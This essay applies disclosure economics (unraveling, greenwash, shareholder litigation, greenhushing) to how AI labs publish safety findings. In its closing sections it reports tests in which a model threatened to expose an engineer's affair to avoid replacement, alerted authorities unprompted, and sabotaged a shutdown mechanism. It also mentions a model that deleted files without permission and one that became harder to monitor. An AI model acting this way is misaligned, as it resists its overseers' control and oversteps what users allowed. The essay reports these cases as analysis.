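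*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of this. A sender who knew the truth and wanted the receiver to guess high could show up to one or up to three pieces of genuine evidence, depending on the version. Some senders had only as many pieces as they could show, while others had 10 or 50 to choose from. Those with no extra evidence often hid bad pieces. Those with extra evidence showed almost as many pieces as they were allowed, mostly their best. Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more to choose from, but not skeptical enough. They misjudged hidden evidence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection distorted their guesses more overall because it was far more common.

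A lab that runs hundreds of tests and reports a few dozen is like the sender with 50 pieces of evidence. Readers who punish gaps will get longer reports from it, but not necessarily more representative ones. For the same reason, Farina and colleagues concluded that requiring senders to show a fixed amount of evidence is largely ineffective when senders have much more to choose from. But they also found that a minority of senders would not show flattering evidence when they knew the truth was bad. Some companies may behave this way, though a reader cannot identify them from a single report.

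Length can also help a company hide bad news. In another laboratory game, described in *Complex Disclosure* (2018) by Jin, Luca and Martin, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make the report. They chose a complicated one more than half the time. This helped the senders because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting the complicated reports. A system card can also run to 200 pages because critics ask for detail and would complain about a short one. But if readers punish silence, a lab could satisfy them with a document that few of them can use.

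### When publishing is costly

Even if readers can check every claim, unraveling can stop early when publishing has a cost. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a company then weighs the benefit of disclosure against its cost, and stays silent if its news falls below some threshold. Without that cost, only the sender with the worst news stays silent, provided that readers know the sender is informed (*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, 2026). In the five-grade example, a cost of 0.7 puts the threshold between 2 and 3, so readers know that a silent lab has a 1 or a 2, but not which.

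A small cost may not prevent full disclosure. If publishing cost 0.4 instead of 0.7, a lab with a 2 would have 1.6 after publishing, which is more than 1.5, and unraveling would be complete. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that costs do not necessarily prevent unraveling, and that full and partial disclosure can both be possible at the same cost. In the example, both are possible at a cost of 0.7. If readers take any silent lab for a 1, a lab with a 2 publishes, because 1.3 is better than 1. Only labs with a 1 then stay silent, so the readers are right. If readers take a silent lab for a 1.5, a lab with a 2 stays silent, and those readers are right too. Harsher readers therefore get more disclosure, without adding to the costs of labs that would have published anyway.

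Verrecchia was mainly concerned with information that would help a company's competitors. AI labs have such information too. If a lab reports that a model has acquired a dangerous ability, rivals learn that the ability is within reach and may speed up in response, which is the worry named in the title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026). Some results could also help someone make a weapon. However, these risks come mainly from particular details, such as a training method or a working attack, and a lab can usually remove the details and still publish the conclusion. The rate at which a model deletes files without permission is of little use to a rival or a terrorist. If a lab withholds a figure like that, it probably fears the reaction. The cost of that reaction rises as the news gets worse, which the example leaves out by fixing the cost of disclosure at 0.7.

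### When a lab may have nothing to publish

Silence is also easier to excuse if readers cannot tell whether the company has any results. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces this explanation to Ronald Dye in 1985 and to Jung and Kwon in 1988. A company with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. A company with no news usually cannot show the difference, because it is hard to prove that one knows nothing. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common theme in the research, which is that unraveling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

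In the five-grade example, suppose that publishing is free again but half of all labs never tested their models. Untested models have an average grade of 3. Labs that know they have a 3, 4 or 5 publish. The silent group is then made up of the untested labs and the tested labs with a 1 or a 2, and its average is about 2.6. A lab with a 2 would look worse if it published, so it stays silent, and outsiders assume that a lab with a 1 is much better than it is. If only one lab in ten were untested, the silent group would average about 1.8, and labs with a 2 would publish. Jung and Kwon concluded that, in general, a company discloses more when outsiders are more confident that it has something to disclose.

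There is little doubt that the largest AI developers run the standard safety tests. If one of them released a powerful model without any results on hacking or biological weapons, few experts would believe that it had not tested for those risks. Outsiders know much less about the rest of a lab's work. They rarely know whether it searched for a particular kind of deception, how many versions of a model it examined, or how a model behaved while only its own staff were using it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) addresses the last of these. It is also less certain that small developers run the standard tests, and many may have run no safety tests at all.

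When readers can't tell whether a silent lab has tested its model, the lab has a reason not to test. A lab that suspects its model would score badly can skip the test and say truthfully that it has no bad results. Readers can treat a missing test as severely as a bad result, but this is unfair to a small company that could not afford the test. A law requiring the test would remove the excuse.

### How people interpret silence in experiments

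Unraveling also requires readers who think badly enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their game, which was close to the five-grade example, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. The receiver then had to state the number, or guess it if the sender had stayed silent. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. Revealing was free, so in theory only senders with a 1 should have stayed silent.

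Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silent senders, and those who guessed too high could keep doing so without finding out.

At the University of Nottingham, Montero and Sheth repeated the version without feedback, with two receivers for each sender. In the basic version, 34 senders and 68 receivers played 30 rounds. They also tried two changes that they thought might make receivers more skeptical. In one, the two receivers could discuss their guesses for up to a minute. In the other, the instructions described the sender as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating.

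| | Basic version | With discussion | Restaurant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who withheld it | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Senders with a 2 who withheld it | 73% | 67% | 68% |
| Senders with a 3 who withheld it | 37% | 31% | 37% |
| Senders with a 4 who withheld it | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Senders with a 5 who withheld it | 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Average number withheld | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Average guess about a withheld number | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |

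In the basic version, receivers overrated silent senders by about 0.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Neither change significantly affected their guesses. But receivers still guessed well below 3, the guess they would have made if they had treated silent senders as average. Their guesses also fell slightly over the 30 rounds, even though nobody told them whether they were right.

Senders caused some of the failure. In the basic version, more than a third of those with a 3 withheld it, although they would have earned more by revealing it, given the guesses that silent senders received. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann also found that senders with better than the worst information concealed it, and suggest that many people follow the chain of reasoning for only a step or two. In Montero and Sheth's experiment, senders who expected a guess below their true number were about 10 percentage points more likely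 to reveal it than other senders. This supports the central idea of unraveling, that people disclose more when they expect others to think badly of silence.

If readers in the example rate silent labs at 2.26, the receivers' average guess, and publishing reduces a lab's payoff by 0.7, labs with a 3, 4 or 5 still publish when readers credit only half of the good news above 3. A lab with a 3 barely benefits, since it ends up with 2.3 instead of 2.26. So readers as skeptical of silence as the receivers could discount good news heavily without stopping the safer labs from publishing.

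Real readers may be less skeptical than the receivers, who saw a blank on the screen and knew the sender had chosen to leave it. A system card that omits a test shows no such blank, and most readers would not know anything was missing. Like the players without feedback, readers who think too well of a silent lab usually never learn what it withheld.

A field experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Failure of unravelling theory?*, Lane and Zhou (2022) sent 12,301 job applications, varying what they told employers about the applicant's degree classification, the grade that British universities award with a degree. In theory, employers should assume that applicants who leave it out have the lowest grade, but the results did not support this. Employers presumably have some practice at reading applications, so experience alone may not make people skeptical enough. But an employer with a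 pile of applications may not ask why one line is missing, while a government expert reviewing a single AI model has more reason to.

Readers may also avoid a conclusion they don't want to reach. *Motivated Skepticism*, by Hagenbach and Saucet, studied disclosure games in which the hidden information mattered to the receivers' self-image. Receivers were much less skeptical when skepticism would have led them to an unwelcome belief about themselves. The experiment did not concern products, but a hospital that has spent a year installing a lab's model might similarly prefer not to wonder about a missing test.

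A few people can show everyone else what AI developers have not disclosed. In an index that compares developers point by point, a company gets no credit for what it leaves out, and a journalist can report that a system card is late. Such critics put pressure on companies to disclose, even if they also distrust much of what companies publish. A critic who ignores all system cards as marketing reduces that pressure, because they won't notice when one is missing.

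Trust can also reduce disclosure. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, studied receivers who could see a public signal related to what the sender knew. When the signal was more favorable, receivers guessed higher about silent senders, and senders disclosed less. Receivers sometimes knew less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was moderately reliable, good enough to change receivers' guesses but too imprecise to replace the missing information. An AI lab's reputation for caution is probably a signal of about that quality. A lab with such a reputation can leave out a bad result more safely than a lab that readers already suspect.

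## How punishing admissions produces silence

In the five-grade example, a moderate discount on good news had little effect once readers drew conclusions from silence. But a penalty on bad news can do lasting damage even then, because it falls on the labs the public most needs to hear from.

### Adding penalties to the five-grade example

Suppose the same five grades are equally common, labs can publish their grades for free, and readers believe every published grade. But a lab that publishes a 3 or lower also suffers a penalty worth 1.2 grades, perhaps because customers cancel contracts or a prosecutor opens an investigation.

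1. Readers at first take a silent lab for an average one, a 3. Labs with a 4 or a 5 publish.
2. The silent labs now have a 1, 2 or 3, so readers rate them 2.
3. A lab with a 3 would be left with 1.8 if it published. That is less than 2, so it stays silent and the process stops.

Without the penalty, the lab with a 3 would have published at this point, and the lab with a 2 would have published after it. Now readers cannot tell the three lowest grades apart, so they give all three labs a 2. The lab with a 3 loses a grade, the lab with a 2 gets the grade it would have got anyway, and the lab with a 1 gains a grade. People who punish admissions because they want safer AI therefore make the least safe lab look safer than it is.

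Disbelief does not add to the silence in this example. If readers also counted only half of a grade's points above 3, labs with a 4 or a 5 would still publish, and the others would still say nothing.

Now suppose that a lab also loses 1.2 if it stays silent, because some customers refuse to buy from a lab that publishes nothing. Silent labs, rated 2, are left with 0.8, so labs with a 3 prefer to publish and keep 1.8. Readers then rate the remaining silent labs 1.5, which leaves them with 0.3, so labs with a 2 publish and keep 0.8. Only labs with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, just as when there were no penalties.

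The reason is simple algebra. Let *g* be a lab's grade and *r* the rating that readers give silent labs, with *P* and *S* again the penalties on disclosure and on silence. A lab with a grade of 3 or lower publishes when *g* − *P* is greater than *r* − *S*, or

*g* − *r* > *P* − *S*.

The size of each penalty drops out, and only the difference between them matters.

| Penalty on disclosing a 3 or lower | Penalty on silence | Difference | Grades that labs publish |
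|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 4, 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The critics in the bottom row are very harsh, but they get as much disclosure as the critics in the top row, who punish nobody. Severity can still affect other decisions. A lab that faces a penalty of 5 whether or not it publishes has a strong reason to improve its model to a 4 before releasing it, or not to release it.

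The table assumes that readers initially think a silent lab is average. If they already assumed that silent labs were 1s and 2s, a lab with a 3 would publish despite a penalty of 1.2, because it would be rated 1.8 for publishing and 1.5 for staying silent. A penalty above 1.5 would still silence it. So disclosure can continue under a somewhat larger penalty in an industry where people already expect reports than in one where reporting is new.

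Silence can also carry a penalty that nobody intended. Punishing admissions silences labs when they can escape the penalty by saying nothing, and the risk of discovery makes escape less likely. Suppose outsiders have a 50 percent chance of discovering a fault that a lab has kept quiet, and they punish it as they would an admission. A lab with a low grade that stays silent then faces an average penalty of 0.6. If we ignore any change in the lab's rating, the difference between the penalties is also 0.6, and labs with a 3 publish again. If the chance of discovery were 60 percent, labs with a 2 would publish too. Carmakers are in a somewhat similar position, since the police count road deaths whatever the makers publish.

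### Critics who punish selective disclosure

Some critics are angrier about a boast that leaves out bad news than about the bad news itself. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) gives the example of two oil companies. BP often publicized its efforts to reduce global warming, and activists denounced it at the 2002 Johannesburg Earth Summit. Exxon attracted less attention from activists, even though it had for years been among the loudest skeptics about climate change.

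Lyon and Maxwell define greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad. They built a mathematical model of how companies respond when activists punish it. In the model, a company has two activities, each of which turns out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know the results yet. He can prove what he knows or keep quiet, but he can't lie. If he reports one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates and may find that he was hiding a failure. If so, the activist harms the company with a boycott or an advertising campaign. The activist never punishes a company for reporting both results, however bad, or for reporting nothing.

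The activist therefore affects only a manager who knows of one success and one failure. If the expected penalty is small, many such managers report just the success. If it is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure, none of them do, and each must choose between reporting both results and reporting neither. Lyon and Maxwell found that the dividing line is

*r* = 1 / (2 − *θ*),

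where *r* is now the chance that an activity succeeds and *θ* (theta) is the chance that the manager knows how it turned out. Companies below the line report everything, and companies above it report nothing.

The table applies their model to three invented companies. A success is worth 1 to shareholders and a failure 0, so a company that reports one of each is worth 1. The last column gives what shareholders would think each company was worth if it said nothing.

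| Company with one success and one failure | Chance of success | Chance that the manager knows | Value if it reports both | Value if it reports neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor prospects | 30% | 50% | 1 | 0.35 |
| Good prospects, poorly informed | 80% | 50% | 1 | 1.27 |
| Good prospects, well informed | 80% | 90% | 1 | 0.57 |

Shareholders already expect the company with poor prospects to fail, so it loses little by admitting a failure and gains a lot by proving a success. It therefore reports both. Shareholders expect the poorly informed company with good prospects to succeed, so it gains little by proving a success, and admitting a failure would shock them. If it says nothing, they can suppose that its manager doesn't know the results yet. Lyon and Maxwell write that such companies may "clam up". The third company has equally good prospects, but shareholders assume that its manager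 knows the results and would have boasted about good ones. They would take silence as a bad sign, so the company reports both successes and failures.

If the expected penalty is moderate, companies with middling prospects may still risk reporting only their successes, because they have a lot to gain from a success and a lot to lose from a failure.

The activists in this model are fairer than the readers described in the charge, because they never punish a company for admitting a failure. They still silence some companies with good prospects, because silence carries no penalty. Other companies in the model respond to the same pressure by becoming completely open, which the charge leaves out.

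Lyon and Maxwell cite evidence that fits their predictions but does not test the whole model. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, major oil companies, not just Exxon, wrote more about environmental issues in their annual reports, on average doubling the space they gave them. Later research on five major environmental incidents found a similar pattern. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to increased scrutiny of companies that people already thought risky. The extra pages may contain reassurance as well as admissions. By contrast, Lyon and Maxwell also cite interviews in which many managers of corporate responsibility programs worried that promoting their good works would look self-serving.

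Applying the model to AI is an inference, but if it holds, a lab with a reputation for caution could resemble either of the companies with good prospects, depending on the subject. On biological weapons, experts assume labs have run tests, so critics who attack selective reporting should get fuller reports. But a lab that looked for a rare form of deception and found a little of it, along with much reassuring behavior, might prefer to omit the subject entirely.

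Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which are internal procedures that include reliably measuring a company's impact. A company that outsiders know measures its impact can no longer pass off silence as ignorance. But companies in the model have no incentive to adopt such a system, because a manager with bad news would rather people think he knew nothing. Earlier research found that many US firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, a well-known standard for such systems, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information about their performance.

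### When honest advice looks dishonest

A company that hopes for repeat business usually has a reason to be honest. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which the wish to look good has the opposite effect and destroys all the value of the relationship.

The expert is a car mechanic. Some cars need a new engine and others only a tune-up, and motorists can't tell which repair their car needs. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a dishonest one sells everybody an engine. Motorists can see which repairs a mechanic has done before, but not whether the cars needed them.

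Suppose that half of all cars need an engine and that motorists think a new mechanic has a 10 percent chance of being dishonest. A dishonest mechanic is twice as likely as an honest one to sell the next customer an engine, so each engine sold doubles the odds that he is dishonest. The probability rises from 10 percent to 18 percent after one engine, 31 percent after two and 47 percent after three. Suppose also that motorists avoid any mechanic they think is more than 40 percent likely to be dishonest.

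1. An honest mechanic whose first two customers both needed engines has reached 31 percent. If the third customer also needs one, saying so will ruin him. If he sells a tune-up, he proves that he is not the dishonest kind. So he sells a tune-up whatever the car needs.
2. Motorists foresee this. They know that a mechanic with two engines on his record will give them a tune-up if he is honest and an engine if he is not, and that neither choice will depend on the car. They stop going to him.
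3. Now a second engine is enough to ruin a mechanic, so one who has sold a single engine has the same reason to avoid selling another. Motorists foresee this too, and stay away from him.
4. The same reasoning applies to a mechanic who has sold no engines at all. Nobody brings him a car, although he is honest and would have liked to do the right repair.

The result depends on special conditions, two of which Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004) identified in *When is Reputation Bad?*. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the expert could do to attract them must carry some risk of making him look bad. Ely and his coauthors also found that the damage need not occur if customers think it likely enough that the expert is committed to acting well regardless of the effect on his reputation.

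None of this research is about AI developers, so applying it to them is an inference. The closest equivalent of the engine is a warning that a new model is dangerously capable. Some readers regard such warnings as advertising that a dishonest lab would publish too. A lab that doesn't want to seem to be advertising might tone down a true warning, and readers who suspected this would learn less from its reports. A lab that withholds a detail because it could help someone build a weapon has a similar problem, since a lab hiding an embarrassing result would give the same reason. A reader who treats reassurances as spin, warnings as hype and admissions as proof of guilt comes close to creating the second condition, in which anything useful a lab might publish could make it look bad.

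The comparison fails in other ways. A mechanic sells only advice and repairs, but a lab sells a model, and can keep selling it after the public has stopped reading its safety reports. The reports might become worthless, but trade would not collapse. People also can't avoid the consequences of AI the way a motorist can avoid a garage. And a lab can make some useful statements that a dishonest lab would be unlikely to make, such as admitting that its own safeguards failed.

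The mechanic's customers also visit only once and care only about their own cars. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. Regulators, large customers and testers such as METR deal with the same few labs over many releases, so they can tolerate an alarming report now in return for honest reports later. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect labs to distort particular statements, but little reason to expect a complete breakdown.

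### What companies do after shareholders sue

The models predict that penalizing disclosure reduces it, but not by how much. Much of the evidence comes from US companies whose shareholders sue them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, examined how companies' communications with investors changed after they were involved in disclosure lawsuits, using 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005.

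After the lawsuits, these companies became less likely to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them, the opposite of what one would expect if lawsuits taught companies to be more open. Their remaining forecasts looked less far ahead, were less likely to contain figures, and gave wider ranges when they did. Investors were also more surprised by later earnings announcements, which is consistent with companies having told them less in advance.

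Rogers and Van Buskirk found that the companies' earnings forecasts were about as accurate as before, which suggests that the companies had not simply lost the ability to predict their earnings. The results also held after accounting for changes of chief executive, demand for disclosure and general trends in how much companies disclose. They concluded that lawsuits encourage companies to cut back on statements they might later be held accountable for.

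*Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), a published comment on their paper, accepts that the decrease appears robust but questions how to interpret it. Companies being sued may disclose less because their lawyers tell them to say as little as possible, and that advice may not apply to companies that merely fear a lawsuit. Some of the missing statements may also have been misleading, in which case investors lost little.

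A better test would use a change that made lawsuits easier or harder to bring for reasons unrelated to any one company. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, thought they had found such a change in the rules for derivative lawsuits, which shareholders bring on a company's behalf against its own managers. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states adopted laws that require shareholders to ask the board of directors to take action before they sue. Boards usually refuse, because the lawsuit would be against most of their own members. Bourveau and colleagues compared companies incorporated in states that had adopted such a law with those incorporated elsewhere in the US. Their data began in 1995 for two measures and in 1998 for earnings forecasts, so they could use only the later adoptions.

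| Type of voluntary disclosure | Observations (one company in one year) | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecasts | 30,873 | +12% |
| Length of management's discussion in the annual report | 19,413 | +7% |
| Voluntary filings about current events | 39,055 | +8% |

The figure for forecasts comes from a logarithmic measure. In terms of the average number of forecasts, the increase was about 29 percent.

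This study could also help to settle an older disagreement about bad news. Some researchers hold that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies disclose bad news sooner, because shareholders are more likely to sue when it comes out late and the share price collapses. In terms of the five-grade example, the lawsuit is a penalty on silence. If so, companies should have disclosed less bad news once lawsuits became harder to bring. Bourveau and colleagues found that companies instead published more forecasts containing bad news and more containing good news, with no significant difference between the two increases. The forecasts also became more precise.

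Even if these results are right, part of the increase in disclosure may have come from greater demand by investors rather than less fear of lawsuits. The increase came mainly from companies that had faced a relatively high risk of a derivative lawsuit and from companies in unpredictable industries, which have more reason to worry that a forecast will prove wrong. This supports the idea that managers had been afraid. But the increase also came mainly from companies whose large investors each held small stakes. Bourveau and colleagues suggest that these investors had relied on lawsuits to control managers and demanded more information when suing became harder. For earnings forecasts, investor demand seemed to be the more important explanation.

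A more serious objection is that the laws may not have reduced lawsuits at all. Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that the laws cut derivative lawsuits by a third. In *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) collected data on derivative lawsuits from 1996 to 2015 and found that the laws had no meaningful effect on them. They also found no evidence of an effect on voluntary disclosure. Toynbee (2021), one of the paper's four authors, explained in a summary of the research that such lawsuits were rare in these states both before and after the laws, and that shareholders could still go to court if they thought a board had refused improperly. Small changes to the statistical method altered which results were significant, and many of the outcomes the four examined had begun to change before the laws took effect.

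Bourveau and colleagues had checked their own data for this last problem and found no increase in disclosure in the year before a law. But if the laws did not make lawsuits rarer, an increase in disclosure cannot show how rarer lawsuits affect disclosure. The 12 percent is therefore weak evidence about the size of the effect. The decrease that Rogers and Van Buskirk found does not depend on these laws, although it comes from companies that shareholders had sued.

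A lawsuit can also affect companies that are not involved in it. Robinson, Skinner and Wang studied how firms responded when their peers were sued over environmental disclosures. They found no evidence that the firms changed their environmental practices. The firms also didn't change their disclosures in response to environmental lawsuits that weren't about disclosure. The results suggested that firms saw more legal risk in disclosing past emissions than in disclosing targets for future emissions. This is unfortunate for the public, because outsiders can more easily check last year's emissions than a promise about the next decade.

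### Companies that hide their good deeds

Companies sometimes conceal good news as well. Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, recorded whether companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental certification, publicized their membership. Some did not, even though an outside organization had certified them.

Carlos and Lewis attribute this to fear of looking hypocritical. Companies whose reputations were under threat were less likely to mention their membership if the threat seemed to contradict what the certificate implied. An oil spill, for instance, contradicts an environmental certificate in a way that an accounting scandal does not. The effect seemed stronger when the audience understood and valued the certificate, and for companies that already had a good environmental reputation, which have more to fear from a charge of hypocrisy. Similarly, Lyon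 and Maxwell found that companies with good prospects are the ones that may go quiet.

The public lost little in this case, because the researchers could establish the index's membership without the companies' help. Much of what an AI lab knows about its own models exists only in its internal records, so the public would lose more if labs went silent in a similar way.

More recently, many companies have stopped talking about their environmental goals, a practice known as greenhushing. According to Grist, the carbon consultancy South Pole found that some 70 percent of sustainability-minded companies were deliberately hiding their climate goals, partly to comply with new regulations and partly to avoid public scrutiny. South Pole advises companies on such goals, so it has a stake in the subject. Its figure also covers only companies already concerned about the climate.

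Researchers have also studied what companies publish, which is better evidence than what they say in surveys. *Staying under the radar*, a European Corporate Governance Institute web summary of a study of US sustainability disclosures, reports that companies began using politically charged terms significantly less in 2024. Many stakeholders still wanted information about sustainability, and regulators outside the United States increasingly required it, but being visibly associated with the subject had begun to hurt some companies. Unlike the lab in the five-grade example, which can only publish its grade or stay silent, real companies can also choose their words, so a company penalized for both disclosure and silence may keep reporting in blander language.

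Companies can talk less about their sustainability work without doing less of it. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) cites a survey of 75 firms in which 85 percent had maintained or expanded their sustainability programs. It also describes a large US company with many electric vehicles that refused to let a journalist write about them. An employee said that President Trump hated electric vehicles and that the company did not want "a target on our backs". The company still used the vehicles, but other companies could no longer learn from its example.

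Bloomberg Law's *‘Greenhushing’ Emerges as Anti-ESG Pressures Mount for Companies* (2025) describes new lawsuits over silence, which accuse companies of failing to explain how environmental and social matters affect their profits. Kushal Bhimjiani, a company lawyer, said that companies face lawsuits for disclosing too much and for disclosing too little, and that some face both at once. The five-grade example suggests that disclosure would recover if the two risks were equal. They seem unlikely to become exactly equal, and for now a company can reduce both by publishing something cautious and vague.

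### Does any of this concern disbelief?

These studies measure responses to lawsuits, political attacks and accusations of hypocrisy. None measures what happens when readers don't believe a company. This gap matters to the claim that blanket skepticism discourages disclosure, because in much of the evidence the people who penalize a company believe what it has told them.

Shareholders who bring a class action over disclosure typically complain that a company misled them or other investors. An investor who never took the company's forecasts seriously would have a weaker complaint. If anything, the lawsuits suggest that a company can get into trouble because people trusted its statements too much. More skeptical investors might have relied less on the forecasts, lost less money when the forecasts proved wrong, and had less reason to sue. Similarly, a politician who attacks a company for owning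 electric vehicles does not doubt that it owns them.

The accusation of hypocrisy is closer to what critics of blanket skepticism have in mind. Someone who dismisses a safety report as public relations is often accusing the lab of faking its concern. If the accusation spreads, a lab with a good reputation for safety may suffer more from publishing a mixed report than from publishing none. Carlos and Lewis give some reason to think companies respond to this fear, but the companies they studied responded to a particular contradiction between their image and their conduct. A skeptic who accuses every lab, whatever it does, gives no lab a special reason to fear the accusation, and may have less effect than a critic who chooses targets carefully.

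The numbers do not apply to AI either. US public companies must by law publish annual reports, and the studies of earnings forecasts measured what companies chose to disclose beyond that. An AI lab that stops disclosing information voluntarily may leave a much larger gap. But there are only a few leading labs, and experts watch each of them closely, so they are more likely to notice a missing system card than investors are to notice that one company among thousands has stopped forecasting its earnings.

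Evidence from other industries probably predicts the form of AI developers' response to penalties better than its size. Companies under threat usually kept disclosing something. After lawsuits, some stopped giving forecasts, but others gave vaguer ones. Firms apparently saw less risk in environmental targets than in figures for past emissions, and in 2024 they began to avoid certain words. A lab under similar pressure would probably still publish a system card, but with less detail. The imaginary lab Alder, which lost a hospital's business after reporting that its model had deleted an employee's files without permission, might write next time that the model "occasionally takes actions beyond the user's request". This would be true, but few readers would realize that it had replaced a more useful sentence. Finding out whether penalties are silencing AI developers therefore requires not only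 counting system cards but also comparing each one with the previous one, to see whether general statements have replaced figures and incidents.

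## What happened to AI developers that disclosed, and to those that did not

If distrust discourages disclosure, then in 2025 and 2026 developers that admitted problems should have suffered more than developers that kept similar problems quiet, and should then have published fewer or vaguer reports. If they suffered more but kept disclosing as much and as clearly as before, that would support only the complaint that the distrust is unfair.

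The first prediction has some support, mainly from Europe, where regulators are preparing to investigate the two companies that announced their own failures most openly. The evidence so far is against the second prediction. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 both drew heavy criticism for things they had published, and both went on to publish more.

### The blackmail headlines

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the model worked inside a made-up company and learned from the company's email that a newer system was about to replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, it frequently threatened to expose the affair. Goldman explained that Anthropic had built the scenario to make the model choose between accepting shutdown and resorting to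 manipulation. In another test, the model alerted the authorities that someone was using it unethically.

News outlets ran headlines saying that the model "will scheme". On social media many people were angrier about the whistleblowing, and some argued that the results gave users reason to distrust both the model and Anthropic. Like the programmer who tested o4-mini and Grok 3 mini, the journalist Kelsey Piper found the same behavior in a rival model. According to Mowshowitz, she got OpenAI's o3 to turn in a user at exactly the point where Opus 4 did. He thought that o3 would also resort to blackmail with far less provocation.

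OpenAI did not entirely avoid alarming coverage. That same weekend Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Anyone with access to a model can run a test like this, so a developer that publishes nothing alarming may still face alarming headlines.

Anthropic kept disclosing. Within months it published the sabotage report that METR reviewed, and by 2026 its system cards ran to more than 200 pages. Length is weak evidence of openness, but Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contained admissions that even a skeptical reader thought the company could have left out.

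Goldman worried mainly that other companies might see how Anthropic was treated and decide to hold back. This is much harder to test, because outsiders usually can't see when a company decides not to run a blackmail test. OpenAI did admit in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, which a company afraid of criticism would be likely to leave out. But this one admission doesn't show whether OpenAI left out anything else.

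### The reports that came late or not at all

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that one was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul. When Google did publish the report, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

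OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and it released GPT-4.1 in April with no card, saying it was not a frontier model. Critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail.

These companies got bad press for their silence. A headline accusing Google of breaking promises to the US government may be no milder than one about a blackmailing model. But neither Nolan and Kahn nor Goldman mentioned a lost customer or an official penalty, and the pledges were voluntary. Google eventually published its card, perhaps partly because of the criticism, although it had promised one before Fortune's article came out.

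The uproar over Opus 4 came too late to explain the delays. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, blamed pressure on companies to be faster than their rivals. Nolan and Kahn also mentioned the new Trump administration, which wanted lighter regulation. Security does not convincingly explain the timing, since Google later published the card. Most likely the companies were not willing to delay their releases for the paperwork.

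### What the Transparency Index adds

The average score of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers many companies, fell between 2024 and 2025. The fall may not be evidence that skepticism discourages disclosure, because the index also changed. Wan and colleagues added companies, rewrote the 100 indicators that make up the score, and changed how they collected information. In 2024 every company in the index submitted its own report, often with facts that it had never published. In 2025 six companies did not submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves.

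The 2024 score was also unusually high. The average was 37 in 2023, the index's first year, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise in 2024 to new information in the companies' reports. The 2025 average, about 40, is close to the 2023 average.

Comparing the companies they scored in both 2024 and 2025 removes the effect of the newcomers, though not of the new indicators.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who gathered the information in 2025 |
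|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | The company |
| OpenAI | −14 | The company |
| Meta | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

The new way of collecting information may explain part of Mistral's fall, but it cannot explain Meta's or OpenAI's. The pattern also doesn't fit the claim that blanket skepticism discourages disclosure. Of these six companies, Anthropic had the most public trouble over a candid safety report, yet it lost only 5 points, even though it did not prepare its own submission and companies that prepared their own tended to score higher. Meta, whose safety report was criticized for containing too little, lost 29 points.

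Most of the index covers topics other than safety findings. A third of the indicators concern the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, and companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it had used. A company might hide these things from competitors, and they might also matter to copyright holders. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists the books in its training data may be giving evidence to people who could sue it. That would be a penalty for disclosure even if no reader doubted safety claims.

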